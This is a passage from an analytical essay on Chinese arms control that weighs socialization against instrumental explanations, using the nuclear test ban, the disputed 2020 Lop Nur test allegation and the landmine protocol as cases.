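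American sanctions were a form of instrumental pressure, but they helped produce some of the experts on whom the socialization reading depends. This makes it difficult to divide the credit between pressure and socialization. American pressure probably gave China more specialists who could persuade others, and those specialists made China better able to carry out what Washington demanded.

### Reassurance while China was weak

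Goldstein's explanation begins with China's position among the great powers. In his chapter in *International Relations Theory and the Asia-Pacific* (Ikenberry and Mastanduno 2003), he describes how China's military exercises near Taiwan and claims in the South China Sea alarmed its neighbours in 1995 and 1996, while the United States was strengthening its alliances with Japan and Australia. China could not afford an arms race, Russia was too weak to be much use as an ally, and few people believed China's denials that it was a threat.

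From 1996, China tried to reassure other states by its actions. Goldstein includes in this effort its agreement to the nuclear test ban, its condemnation of the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests in 1998, and its greater flexibility towards Southeast Asia. Johnston heard Chinese diplomats begin to speak of mutual security in the same years. Goldstein warns against mistaking the change for "a conversion to supranational values". He points out that China still refused to discuss its sovereignty disputes in multilateral forums.

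His best evidence comes from 1999. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, Chinese leaders briefly considered openly opposing the United States, but by late summer they had decided against it. The war in Kosovo had convinced them that American superiority would last longer than they had thought, and they saw no substitute for a working relationship with Washington. They had become more suspicious of American intentions but kept cooperating, which suggests they were thinking mainly about relative power.

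Goldstein expected China to continue this strategy for at least several more decades, but described two developments that might end it sooner. If great powers seriously threatened China while it was still weak, it would look for a strong ally. If its relative power rose dramatically, or its rivals withdrew from international affairs, it might stop reassuring others and try to reshape the international system to suit itself.

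China changed sooner than Goldstein had expected. In his later *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping* (2020), he writes that China's conduct from about 2008 no longer matched its talk of a peaceful rise. Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, continued to reassure other states but also pressed for reform of the international order and resisted challenges to China's core interests more firmly. In 2018 Xi called on China to help lead the reform of global governance. *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* (2018) treats this call as a clear step beyond the language of earlier leaders.

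Goldstein therefore predicted the direction of change correctly but misjudged how long it would take. He also never said how much China's power would have to rise, so anyone can claim afterwards that it had or had not risen enough. A demand for reform does not break any treaty, so the more direct test for arms control is whether China accepts less restraint as it grows stronger. That makes the expansion of its nuclear arsenal since 2020 especially relevant.

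Scott Kastner, Margaret Pearson and Chad Rector (2018) offer more specific conditions in *China's Strategic Multilateralism*. They argue that a rising power can invest in an international regime, accept it as it stands and leave most of the work to others, or hold out for better terms. Its choice depends partly on whether the other members think the regime can succeed without its help. If they do, the rising power has little leverage and will usually accept the existing regime. If they think its help is necessary, it has reason to invest when the regime's failure would hurt it more than the established powers, and can hold out when failure would hurt it less.

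This theory of bargaining doesn't require China to care about relative power for its own sake. It still gives a reason to expect a stronger China to be a harder negotiator, since growth makes a country more necessary to others and often gives it better alternatives. The NPT had operated for more than two decades without China, so China was in a poor position to demand changes when it joined. China would have much more room to bargain over a treaty that could not work without it. One advantage of this approach is that an observer can estimate both conditions, at least roughly, before China acts.

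### How far "interest" can stretch

The main weakness of the instrumental reading is that almost anything, including prestige, can count as an interest. In *Beyond Realism*, Yeo argues that China is unlikely to accept nuclear arms control because limits would hold back its search for status, but that it might accept if governments presented arms control as a mark of leadership. Both claims are reasonable, but together they are consistent with China either accepting or rejecting arms control.

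Goldstein's chapter has a similar problem. He explains China's refusal to devalue its currency during the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 as a way to build a reputation for responsibility. He adds that if China had eventually been forced to devalue, the delay would have helped it to blame others. On this account, China would have served its strategy whether or not it devalued. Likewise, if other diplomats' approval counted as an interest, social influence would become instrumental compliance by definition.

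Some of these arguments are easier to test than others. Downs and colleagues propose measuring an agreement's depth from the situation when states sign, or from the trend beforehand, so the measure need not depend on later compliance. Their argument would be weakened if states kept a deep agreement for many years with no prospect of punishment. Medeiros accepts that American pressure does not explain why China joined the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention, so his argument can at least fail in particular cases.

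The instrumental reading is more useful if "interest" covers only things an observer can identify in advance, such as export income, access to technology, military strength and the likely response of rivals. With that narrow definition, though, the reading gets some cases wrong. For instance, it cannot easily explain why China stayed out of the NPT for so long. One could add China's standing among developing countries to the list, but adding it only after seeing what China did would not be a prediction.

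## How to tell an internalized norm from strategic compliance

Suppose a foreign buyer offers a state-owned company good money for missile parts, and its government, which has promised not to allow such exports, blocks the sale. The government may think that spreading missiles is wrong. It may also fear sanctions, want a trade agreement that a scandal would ruin, or dislike being criticized at the next conference. An outside observer sees only the blocked sale, which fits both the socialization reading and the instrumental one.

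Analysts can always invent a story in which a state acted as if it were pursuing its own interest. In *Why Comply?* (2001), the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel quotes another theorist's warning that this does not make self-interest the right default explanation. The story also has to describe people's actual motives better than its rivals do. Stories about conviction need the same scrutiny, since they are just as easy to invent. To choose between the two, analysts have to find situations in which different motives would lead to different conduct.

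### A simple decision rule

Some rough accounting helps to find those situations. A state complies with a commitment when:

material benefit + expected punishment avoided + status gained + weight on the norm > cost of complying

Material benefit includes trade, technology and the security that comes from other states' restraint. Expected punishment is the harm a punishment would do multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so a sanction that would do 10 units of harm, with a 30 percent chance of detection, counts as 3. Status includes approval gained and shame avoided. The weight on the norm is how much decision-makers would give up to follow the rule because they think it is right, for example by losing sales, forgoing weapons or admitting inspectors to secret sites.

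Nobody can measure these terms in common units, and governments rarely make such calculations. The rule is useful because it shows what should happen when one term changes. The table gives invented scores for three hypothetical states, each with a compliance burden of 5.

| State | Material benefit | Punishment avoided | Status | Norm | Total | Total without material benefit | Total when nobody is watching |
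|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Status-seeking | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Convinced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

At first all three states comply, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If the material benefit disappears, only the calculating state stops complying. If nobody is watching, the states have no punishment to fear or status to gain, and only the convinced state still complies. If the cost rose to 9, all three would break the commitment, so a breach under great pressure does not prove that the norm had no influence.

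The instrumental reading explains compliance by material gains, losses and punishment, which a realist would measure against what rivals gain and lose. The socialization reading accepts that these matter but adds the weight China gives to the norm itself. Johnston's concept of mimicking fits this framework badly, because officials who copy others are not weighing any of these considerations.

Persuasion is hard to classify as either internalization or strategic compliance. If foreign scientists convince Chinese officials that a weapon has little military use, the officials will think they lose less by giving it up, although their values have not changed. Checkel separates simple learning, in which new information changes an actor's strategy, from complex learning, in which dealing with others changes what the actor wants. Johnston's definition of persuasion covers both. But officials who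 have changed their minds only about the facts will comply only as long as they believe those facts, so in most situations their state will behave like one that complies strategically.

### Why both readings claim status

Johnston counts the desire for status as a form of socialization, but a realist can call it another interest. In *Status as a Reward* (2021), the legal scholar Ian Johnstone sets out three motives for seeking status that Johnston distinguishes: gaining material rewards, improving the state's reputation, and enjoying status as a good in itself because it gives people a sense of their own worth. A realist can easily accept the first two. Only the third requires socialization, and it depends on public recognition from a group to which officials belong or want to belong.

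*International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks, 2005) distinguishes acculturation from both coercion and persuasion. Under coercion, disapproval matters because it leads to material losses, whereas under acculturation the disapproval is itself the penalty, and people may conform in public without accepting the norm in private. A state cannot feel this pressure itself, so somebody inside it must. Goodman and Jinks suggest that this may be the leaders, interest groups that then persuade the leaders, or a domestic public that persuades or coerces them. Johnstone points out that Goodman and Jinks do not specify exactly how this happens.

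A status-seeking state behaves like a convinced state when material rewards end and like a calculating state when it can cheat in secret, so it seems best to treat status as a separate motive. If an observer could have foreseen that approval would bring material benefits, the case supports the instrumental reading. Otherwise it supports social influence, though neither result shows that anyone has internalized the norm.

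### Playing a role and believing in it

Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, considers three ways institutions may socialize their members: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion (his term for persuasion). In his view, socialization has succeeded only when compliance lasts and does not depend on particular material rewards or sanctions.

He then distinguishes two types of internalization. In Type I, officials learn what the group expects and act accordingly, "irrespective of whether they like the role or agree with it". A delegate might file a yearly declaration because delegations are expected to. In Type II, officials adopt the group's interests, or even its identity, and follow the rule because they think it is right. In both types, officials have stopped acting on calculations of gain and loss, so by this definition a state that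 still acts on them has not been socialized, even if it fully complies.

Calculation is easy to confuse with role playing. Acharya (2011), in *Asian Regional Institutions and the Possibilities for Socializing the Behavior of States*, at one point describes Type I, or role playing, as a response to incentives, although the definition he quotes from Checkel rules this out. He also thinks neither type fits Asia well and proposes a Type III, in which states act on interests and norms at the same time, more or less permanently. Their values may never change fully, but he believes they will not return to their old conduct.

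China is one of his three main examples, along with Vietnam and India. In his account, China joined the ASEAN Regional Forum partly to calm fears of its rise and to limit Taiwan's influence in Southeast Asia, and then came to accept multilateral talks on some disputes but not on Taiwan.

Under the decision rule, a Type III state gives the norm some weight, but often not enough to outweigh what it would lose by complying. This probably describes many governments, but it is hard to disprove because a state with mixed motives might comply or not. Acharya's claim that the change is irreversible is the part of his argument that evidence could most clearly refute. He also named a test in advance, saying that further progress toward a full code of conduct for the South China Sea would help show how far China had internalized multilateralism.

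### Five tests

All but one of the tests below change or remove a term in the decision rule. The other compares the reasons officials give in different settings. Status has its own column because it sometimes leads to the same behaviour as material interest and sometimes to the same behaviour as conviction.

| Test | Instrumental compliance | Conformity for status | Internalized norm |
|---|---|---|---|
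| Compliance at real cost | Stops when the cost exceeds material gains and expected punishment | Continues while approval seems worth the cost | Continues, up to some limit |
| Compliance when no one is watching | Stops if cheating pays | Stops if cheating pays | Continues |
| Persistence after the payoffs change | Weakens | Continues while the group still cares | Continues |
| Private and public reasoning | Principle in public, advantage in private | Principle in public, image in private | The same reasons in both |
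| Conduct before different audiences | Depends on who can reward or punish | Depends on whose approval officials want | Varies little |

Compliance that requires a real sacrifice is the easiest of these to look for, but it can mislead if there is a hidden inducement. Somebody who did not know what Washington was offering in 1997 might have thought China banned nuclear cooperation with Iran out of conviction. The people who decide to comply may also not be the ones who make the sacrifice, as when a ban hurts the army but barely affects the leaders.

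States may also disagree about what a norm requires. *China and International Normative Order* (Mao 2019) compares China's response to three norms. China complied fully with the principle that countries have common but differentiated responsibilities for climate change, complied partly with United Nations sanctions on North Korea, and rejected international adjudication in the South China Sea. Mao argues that China broadly accepts such norms in principle but disputes how they apply, and that their ambiguity makes such disputes likely. This is a reasonable argument for not treating every disagreement as a breach. But China complied most fully with the norm that asks less of developing countries, among which it counts itself, so how much each norm demands of China could explain much of the pattern.

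The best way to tell conviction from a desire for approval is to look at what officials do in secret. *Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, explains that people who conform to be liked often change their public behaviour without changing their private opinions. The chapter concerns individuals, but an official who cares only about other delegations' approval should likewise have no reason to keep a promise when those delegations cannot see what is happening.

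Unobserved behavior is hard to study because nobody is collecting evidence at the time. Evidence may emerge years later from archives, defectors or better monitoring, but it will be lopsided, because a secret violation attracts attention once discovered, while years of unobserved compliance leave little trace. A government might also comply because it wrongly believes that others can see what it is doing, or its companies might cheat without its knowledge, as some Chinese exporters may have done in the 1980s.

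Compliance that continues after its original rewards end, or after a rival pulls ahead, can be a sign that a state has internalized the norm. But a policy can also continue for years out of habit, because a ministry's budget depends on it, or because a new reward has replaced the old one unnoticed. Abandoning a commitment is ambiguous too. China lost interest in new arms control talks when the United States planned missile defences, which fits the instrumental reading, but a government that sincerely believed in mutual restraint might have done the same if it thought the other side had stopped restraining itself.

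Checkel offers a practical method for studying private reasoning. To learn how Germany and Ukraine responded to new European norms on citizenship and minority rights, he interviewed 85 people involved in the policy debates, some of them twice. He asked those who had taken part in small meetings whether coercion, bargaining, imitation or persuasion best described what happened there. He then checked the interviews against the press, specialist publications and confidential documents. People who only pretended to be persuaded would probably give different reasons in other settings, and people who only imitated others would have few reasons to give. He found that calculation explained more in Germany, and persuasion more in Ukraine, where many officials were new to their roles.

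This method is difficult to apply to China because few internal records are open. Even a good record of a private meeting could mislead, since a diplomat who sincerely believes in a treaty may still talk about national advantage because generals find that argument convincing. China's Foreign Ministry won the debate over the nuclear test ban by appealing to national interests, but its officials may have had other reasons too. Consistency doesn't always indicate conviction either, because a government that openly justifies a treaty by self-interest can also be consistent. And officials who sound sincere may have held the same views before they attended any meetings, and chosen the job because of them.

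Changes of audience are easier to observe. Johnstone cites Courtney Fung's argument that China sees itself as both a great power and a leading member of the Global South, and wants approval from both groups. When the two groups want different things, a government that believes in a norm should act much the same before both. Differences in tone are weak evidence because all diplomats adjust their language. Votes, exports and access for inspectors are better evidence. Even then, a change in conduct may reflect who is in the delegation, as it may have when PLA officers attended the ASEAN Regional Forum's 1997 meeting in Beijing.

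### How much a kept promise proves

Since all the tests can mislead, it helps to measure how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over the other. The likelihood ratio does this by dividing the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true by its probability if the other is true. A ratio near 1 means the evidence hardly helps to choose between them.

Suppose a treaty demands little of its members. To use invented numbers, 95 out of 100 states that had internalized its norm would keep it, and so would 90 out of 100 purely calculating states, partly because states tend to join only treaties they already mean to keep. Compliance is then about 1.06 times as likely (95 divided by 90) from a state that has internalized the norm as from one that is only calculating. An observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing a state comply,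 raise the chance of an internalized norm only from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

Suppose that a treaty requires a state to give up a weapon it wants, and that 70 of the 100 convinced states would comply but only 20 of the 100 calculating ones. Compliance is then 3.5 times as likely from a convinced state, and observing it raises the chance of an internalized norm from 50 to about 78 percent. It would take compliance with 24 treaties that require little sacrifice to raise the chance as much, even if each one counted as independent evidence. They seldom would, because the same government may have complied with them all for the same reason.

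With the same invented numbers, 30 convinced states and 80 calculating states would break the demanding treaty, so a breach would lower the chance of an internalized norm from 50 to about 27 percent. Only 5 convinced states and 10 calculating states would break the easy treaty, and a breach would lower the chance to about 33 percent. Breaking the easy treaty is therefore much stronger evidence than keeping it.

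All of this depends on estimating the payoffs correctly. Suppose another government had secretly offered a reward for keeping the burdensome treaty, so that 60 of the 100 calculating states would keep it instead of 20. The ratio would fall from 3.5 to about 1.17, and the chance of an internalized norm would rise only to about 54 percent, though an observer who didn't know about the reward would still put it at 78 percent.

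## The nuclear test ban: a costly signature and a disputed explosion

Complying with an easy treaty reveals almost nothing about a state's motives, so the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) deserves closer study than most of the agreements China signed in the 1980s and 1990s. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. China signed in 1996 even though it wanted to modernize its small arsenal and its weapons scientists were asking for more tests. This is the strongest evidence for the socialization reading in China's arms control record, but it is weaker than it first appears, and since February 2026 the United States has accused China of secretly breaking the ban.

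### What China gave up

Weapons designers use test explosions to learn whether a warhead works, how reliable it is and how much smaller they can make it. The United States had conducted about 1,050 tests and China 45 by the time both stopped. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, argues that the treaty froze this gap and locked China's weapons programme at a low technical level, especially in reliability and new warhead design. Wu, who teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that the history of test bans taught China to distrust arms control. As China saw it, the superpowers proposed limits on testing once they had tested enough themselves.

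The Americans could also make up for lost tests more easily. They spent heavily on keeping their warheads reliable without explosions, while there was no firm sign in 1996 that China could design new warheads by computer simulation. Signing therefore meant giving up the chance to catch up. A realist concerned with relative gains would expect a government in that position to refuse, just as China might refuse a cap on frontier AI that froze it behind the United States. But China kept its existing deterrent, because its strategy was to threaten retaliation against an attacker's cities, which did not require warheads as good as American ones.

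### Bargaining in Geneva

Negotiations opened in the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994. China asked for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which it said might help economic development, but such explosions can also yield information useful for weapons. China also wanted strict rules for on-site inspections, in which international inspectors search the area of a suspicious event. It feared that countries with better satellites and sensors would use their own intelligence to demand inspections for political reasons.

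| China's demand | Outcome in the treaty |
|---|---|
| An exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions | Dropped. A conference ten years after the treaty takes effect may reconsider the matter, but only by consensus |
| No use of national intelligence to justify an inspection | Mostly dropped. States may use data from their own technical means if they respect international law and other states' sovereignty |
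| Approval of each inspection by two-thirds of a 51-member council, or 34 votes | Partly won. An inspection needs 30 votes, where an earlier draft required a simple majority of 26 |
| Ratification by all nuclear-capable states before the treaty takes effect | Won, with support from Britain and Russia. The treaty names 44 states |

Gill and Medeiros think China's opening positions helped its nuclear testers by leaving open the possibility of further explosions and slowing the talks. In early June 1996 China announced that it would stop after one more test, and soon afterwards dropped its main objections.

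India announced that same June that it would not sign. Given the demand about ratification, China could therefore expect the treaty to stay out of force for years. This made signing less binding in law, although signing still meant an end to open testing.

### Foreign pressure and the argument in Beijing

While its diplomats negotiated, China exploded six devices between June 1994 and July 1996, about twice its average rate. These tests left it increasingly isolated. The Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France resumed testing in September 1995 but finished the following January. In May 1995, NPT members had agreed to make the treaty permanent, largely because the nuclear powers promised serious efforts at disarmament, including a test ban. That December, China opposed a UN General Assembly resolution urging an end to testing.

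Japan suspended the grant portion of its aid after China's test in May 1995, and in August it froze grants for the rest of the year. Some analysts thought China cancelled a test planned for that autumn to avoid losing more aid. After the test of July 1996, Japan considered also withholding its low-interest loans, which made up most of its official funding for China, but did not do so. Once China signed the treaty, the two governments began negotiating a new loan package of about $5.3 billion, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore the grants.

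Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie west of China's test site at Lop Nur, formally protested, and demonstrators gathered at Chinese embassies in their capitals. President Jiang Zemin said that China understood their environmental concerns but that there was no evidence of harm.

In Beijing, the objections came mainly from the army and the weapons laboratories. They did not oppose a ban in principle, but argued that China was "not technically ready" for one. They worried especially that American missile defences might one day stop a Chinese retaliatory strike, and that China could not respond without tests. Opinion did not split strictly between soldiers and diplomats. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, called the American demand for a ban on all explosions "unreasonable" early in 1996. Zou Yunhua, an army officer who served on the delegation in Geneva, had written two years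 earlier that a test ban was inevitable.

The Foreign Ministry led the push for signing. According to Gill and Medeiros's interviews, its officials argued that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. They also promised practical benefits, including more room for diplomacy, a stronger NPT, a calmer setting for economic growth, and further disarmament by Washington and Moscow. Sha Zukang, then China's ambassador in Geneva, was especially active in making this case to military leaders.

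The leadership sided with the ministry. On 29 July 1996 China conducted its last acknowledged test and declared a moratorium. In its statement, the government described the decision partly as a response to "the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states" and praised the people who had built the bomb at some length. China signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

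### Status, aid or finished work

Johnston attributes the signature to social influence. He argues that China signed to avoid the shame of standing alone against a treaty that almost everyone else wanted, especially the developing countries it had long claimed to speak for. The chronology fits this explanation well, since China's isolation grew through 1995 and 1996. Both the ministry's private argument and the government's public statement also referred to what other states thought.

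Aid explains much less, because China kept testing after Japan froze the grants and had already announced the end of its testing before Japan considered restricting the much larger loans. American sanctions explain even less. Gill and Medeiros describe the pressure over the test ban as multilateral, in contrast to American pressure over exports to Iran, and they record no American penalty for refusing to sign.

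A more serious rival explanation is that China had finished the tests it most needed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, Chinese designers used their last tests to perfect a smaller, lighter warhead, because the existing ones were too heavy for the mobile missile that became the backbone of China's force. In these years China also tested in July or August for the first time, outside its usual season, which suggests it was in a hurry. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress alleged that China had stolen American warhead designs, and the Chinese government replied that it had mastered miniaturization by itself in the 1970s and 1980s. Whichever account is true, Chinese leaders may have trusted their warheads more than foreigners assumed.

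Technical readiness seems to explain the date of the signature better than the decision to sign. From the start of the talks, Chinese leaders said they wanted a treaty by the end of 1996, and Gill and Medeiros infer that they had decided in principle by 1993 or earlier. The laboratories were therefore probably working to a political deadline, and they still wanted more tests when it arrived. An early decision would also weaken the version of the socialization reading in which the negotiations persuaded China's leaders, since any persuasion would have had to happen before the talks began.

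India's refusal shows that a state could resist the same pressure. India also cared about its standing among developing countries, yet it blocked consensus on the treaty in August 1996, and supporters had to take the text to the General Assembly for adoption. One difference is that China already had a tested arsenal and a recognized right under the NPT to keep it. India had neither, so it had more to lose from a test ban. China's smaller loss may be part of the reason shame worked on it.

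Three of the five tests for telling conviction from calculation apply to the decision to sign. China made a real sacrifice by signing, which supports socialization, though the evidence would be stronger if China had stopped testing in 1994 with its new warhead unfinished. Officials' private arguments about China's image suggest a concern for status more than a belief that testing was wrong, although they may have had other reasons too. Comparing audiences reveals little, because by September 1996 China's neighbours, most developing countries and the other nuclear powers all wanted it to sign. China apparently valued their approval highly, but not enough to give up its last series of tests, which had disappointed nearly all of them over the previous two years.

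### A signatory for thirty years

China's conduct after 1996 is relevant to the other two tests: whether compliance lasts when the payoffs change and whether it continues when nobody is watching. China has still not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Waiting for the United States makes sense for a calculating government, since ratifying first would bind China without binding its main rival. A government that mainly wanted approval could have ratified and looked better than the Americans. One that thought testing was wrong would have had little reason to wait, since it did not intend to test anyway. China's failure to ratify is therefore evidence against an internalized norm and, less strongly, against the status explanation.

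On the other hand, China has announced no test since 1996, even while enlarging its arsenal. It has conducted only 45 tests, so it would probably learn more from new ones than the United States or Russia would, and it has continued to forgo that knowledge. But an open Chinese test would also have freed the United States to resume testing, so a government calculating its own interests could reasonably have kept to the moratorium for as long as the others did.

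China's record on sharing data is mixed. The treaty's International Monitoring System is a network of stations, some of them in China, that monitor for explosions and send their readings to a data centre in Vienna. In June 2020 the US State Department reported that China had been "frequently blocking the flow of data" from its stations, as quoted in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Two months earlier, the test ban organization had said that data from the Chinese stations had arrived without interruption since the end of August 2019, after a break that began in 2018. An interruption might conceal a test, but it might also reflect the Chinese military's habitual secrecy.

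### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out secret nuclear tests. He named one date, 22 June 2020, and said that China had also been preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. The United States had the speech circulated as an official document, the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls the speech the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

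The published evidence is one weak seismic signal. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reports that he told the Conference the signal indicated a single explosion and was not consistent with mining or an earthquake. Independent experts did not immediately agree, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), and Yeaw declined to say whether Washington had other intelligence.

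American officials have described the explosion's size differently. In February Yeaw said the yield was unclear, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. In March the head of the agency that maintains American warheads spoke of Chinese tests "in the hundreds of tons", as reported in Axios' *China's nuke tests "are not small," NNSA boss says* (2026). By September the allegation was of a 10-ton explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

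These figures may be compatible. DiNanno said that China had used decoupling, exploding a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which estimated that decoupling in hard rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. An explosion of 300 tons, muffled thirtyfold, would look like one of 10 tons. The published accounts don't make clear whether the 10 tons is the apparent or the real yield.

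The difference matters for judging what China would have gained. According to the same report, tests below 100 tons are useful for checking safety and developing simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 and 1,000 tons can help improve warhead designs, the kind of work China gave up in 1996.

The test ban organization could neither confirm nor dismiss the charge. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the monitoring system had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The coordinates he gave are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which fits poorly with a single explosion, although the positions of such faint events are uncertain. Floyd said that the system can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, that both events were far below that level, and that their cause could not be determined with confidence from this data alone.

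Other specialists have not settled the matter either. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look similar, particularly when only one good station has recorded it. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the day's data by comparing the shapes of seismic waves, starting from three possibilities: an explosion too small for the network to detect, one that the data centre missed, or no event at all. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from March and June 2020, which neither support nor disprove the charge.

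A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Zhou (2026) repeats this position in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, published in the state-owned China Daily. The denial proves little, because China would have made it whether or not it was guilty. But the United States did have a motive for the accusation, since President Trump had said in October 2025 that it would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno recalled that announcement just before he made the charge. TWZ points out that the State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned such a test. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, adds that no other government had confirmed it.

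### Quiet talks and disputed visits

In 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed the charge on the margins of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks in September, and the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva summarized the Journal's report. The Americans pressed for an answer, the Chinese denied the test, and the two sides agreed to meet again in October. They were discussing new forms of verification and ways to reduce risks, but had not begun to negotiate an arms control agreement.

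Accounts conflict over what each side offered. In early October, Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN's source said that China had raised the idea first and that the talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. On 9 October, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that they had not proposed the visits.

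Such visits would have a precedent. According to the American Foreign Service Association's magazine, AFSA, the physicist Yang Fujia once arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to tour nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur. If China did propose visits, it was offering to give up some of the secrecy that its military values highly. But a tour of laboratories would reveal little about what happened at a test site in 2020, so even a government with something to hide could have offered one.

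The mood had worsened by then. On 8 October Yeaw repeated the charge at a public event at the United Nations that several diplomats called "confrontational". When the American mission announced the event, it described the norm against testing as "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty".

### What the charge would mean for each reading

If the charge is true, China broke the ban when it thought nobody could see, which would be strong evidence against an internalized norm. Defenders of the socialization reading might reply that the army acted without the leaders' knowledge, or that Chinese officials thought the ban allowed very small explosions. The second reply is weak, because the nuclear powers agreed during the negotiations that the treaty forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States also claims that the army hid the test because it knew it was breaking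 a commitment.

A proven violation would support the instrumental reading most, but Johnston's explanation of the signature would still hold, since a government that wants approval can still cheat in secret. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy quoted by Newsday, thinks such tests would severely damage China's reputation as a responsible nuclear power. The ban would also have had some effect even so, because a government that limited itself to one muffled explosion of 10 tons, or even a few hundred tons, would have gone without the full-scale tests its scientists wanted in 1996.

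If the charge is false, China avoided even tiny explosions while it was building up its arsenal and the international monitoring system could not reliably identify anything below 500 tons. That restraint would be better evidence of an internalized norm than the signature, but a calculating government might also have held back because it feared getting caught. Liang cites two American specialists who think that comparison with past explosions could reveal new ones of only a few tons at known test sites.

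A false charge could also weaken China's reasons to comply in future. Wu writes that public criticism and pressure confirm Beijing's view of arms control as a political tool. If China observed the ban and the United States still accused it of cheating, Chinese officials would have reason to conclude that compliance does not earn approval.

Open American testing would distinguish between the explanations more clearly than the 2020 signal has. It would remove the main strategic reason for China's moratorium, and on the instrumental reading China would soon test too, because it has the most to learn from testing. If China wants approval, its response should depend on whether other countries still condemned testing. Only a government that believed in the ban would be likely to keep its moratorium even if other countries had come to accept testing.

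## Landmines: accepting the weaker treaty and refusing the ban

China's motives for signing the test ban are hard to separate, but its decisions on landmines allow a closer comparison. In 1996 China accepted a protocol that regulates mines, and in 1997 it refused a convention that bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. China had much the same leadership, army and borders both times, so differences in the treaties or in the pressure to join them should explain why it accepted one and refused the other.

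### What the 1996 protocol required

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, and in May 1996 they agreed on a stricter version of its protocol on mines, known as Amended Protocol II.

Under the amended protocol, every antipersonnel mine must be detectable, with a signal on a mine detector at least as strong as that from eight grams of iron. At least 90 percent of mines outside fenced, marked and guarded fields must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must disable most of the rest, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Members may not export mines that the protocol forbids them to use, and may supply mines only to states.

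The protocol has no inspectors and does not limit stockpiles. An army may still lay long-lived mines if it fences, marks and guards the field. The protocol also let members wait up to nine years before applying the detectability and self-destruction rules to their existing mines, which China chose to do.

China still had something to lose. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2022), a country profile from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' research project, calls China one of the world's largest producers and exporters of antipersonnel mines. Two state-owned companies had made at least 22 types. In 1996 China suspended exports of mines that did not meet the protocol's standards, and since 1997 it has made only mines that destroy and deactivate themselves. But this was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up nuclear tests, because the army could keep using its old mines until late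 2007 and keep long-lived ones in fenced border fields after that.

### Why China accepted it

Johnston treats the protocol, like the test ban, as a case of social influence. As Ambrosetti summarizes his evidence, the army stood to lose from both agreements, and it wanted to continue its profitable mine sales. Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would spare China condemnation and preserve its image as a "responsible" great power. Johnston also argues that neither commitment helped China increase its relative power.

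China's acceptance of the protocol is weaker evidence of socialization than the test ban, because the protocol required so little that a government acting only out of self-interest might have accepted it too. Accepting it may also have helped China resist the growing campaign for a total ban.

Social pressure and self-interest may both have shaped the result. In *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of conventional arms control during the Cold War, Mantilla argues that states create face-saving compromises when social pressure for an institution clashes with lasting disagreement about its merits. If this argument applies to the mines protocol, states adopted new rules because of social pressure but kept them weak because they still disagreed about their merits.

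### The ban China refused

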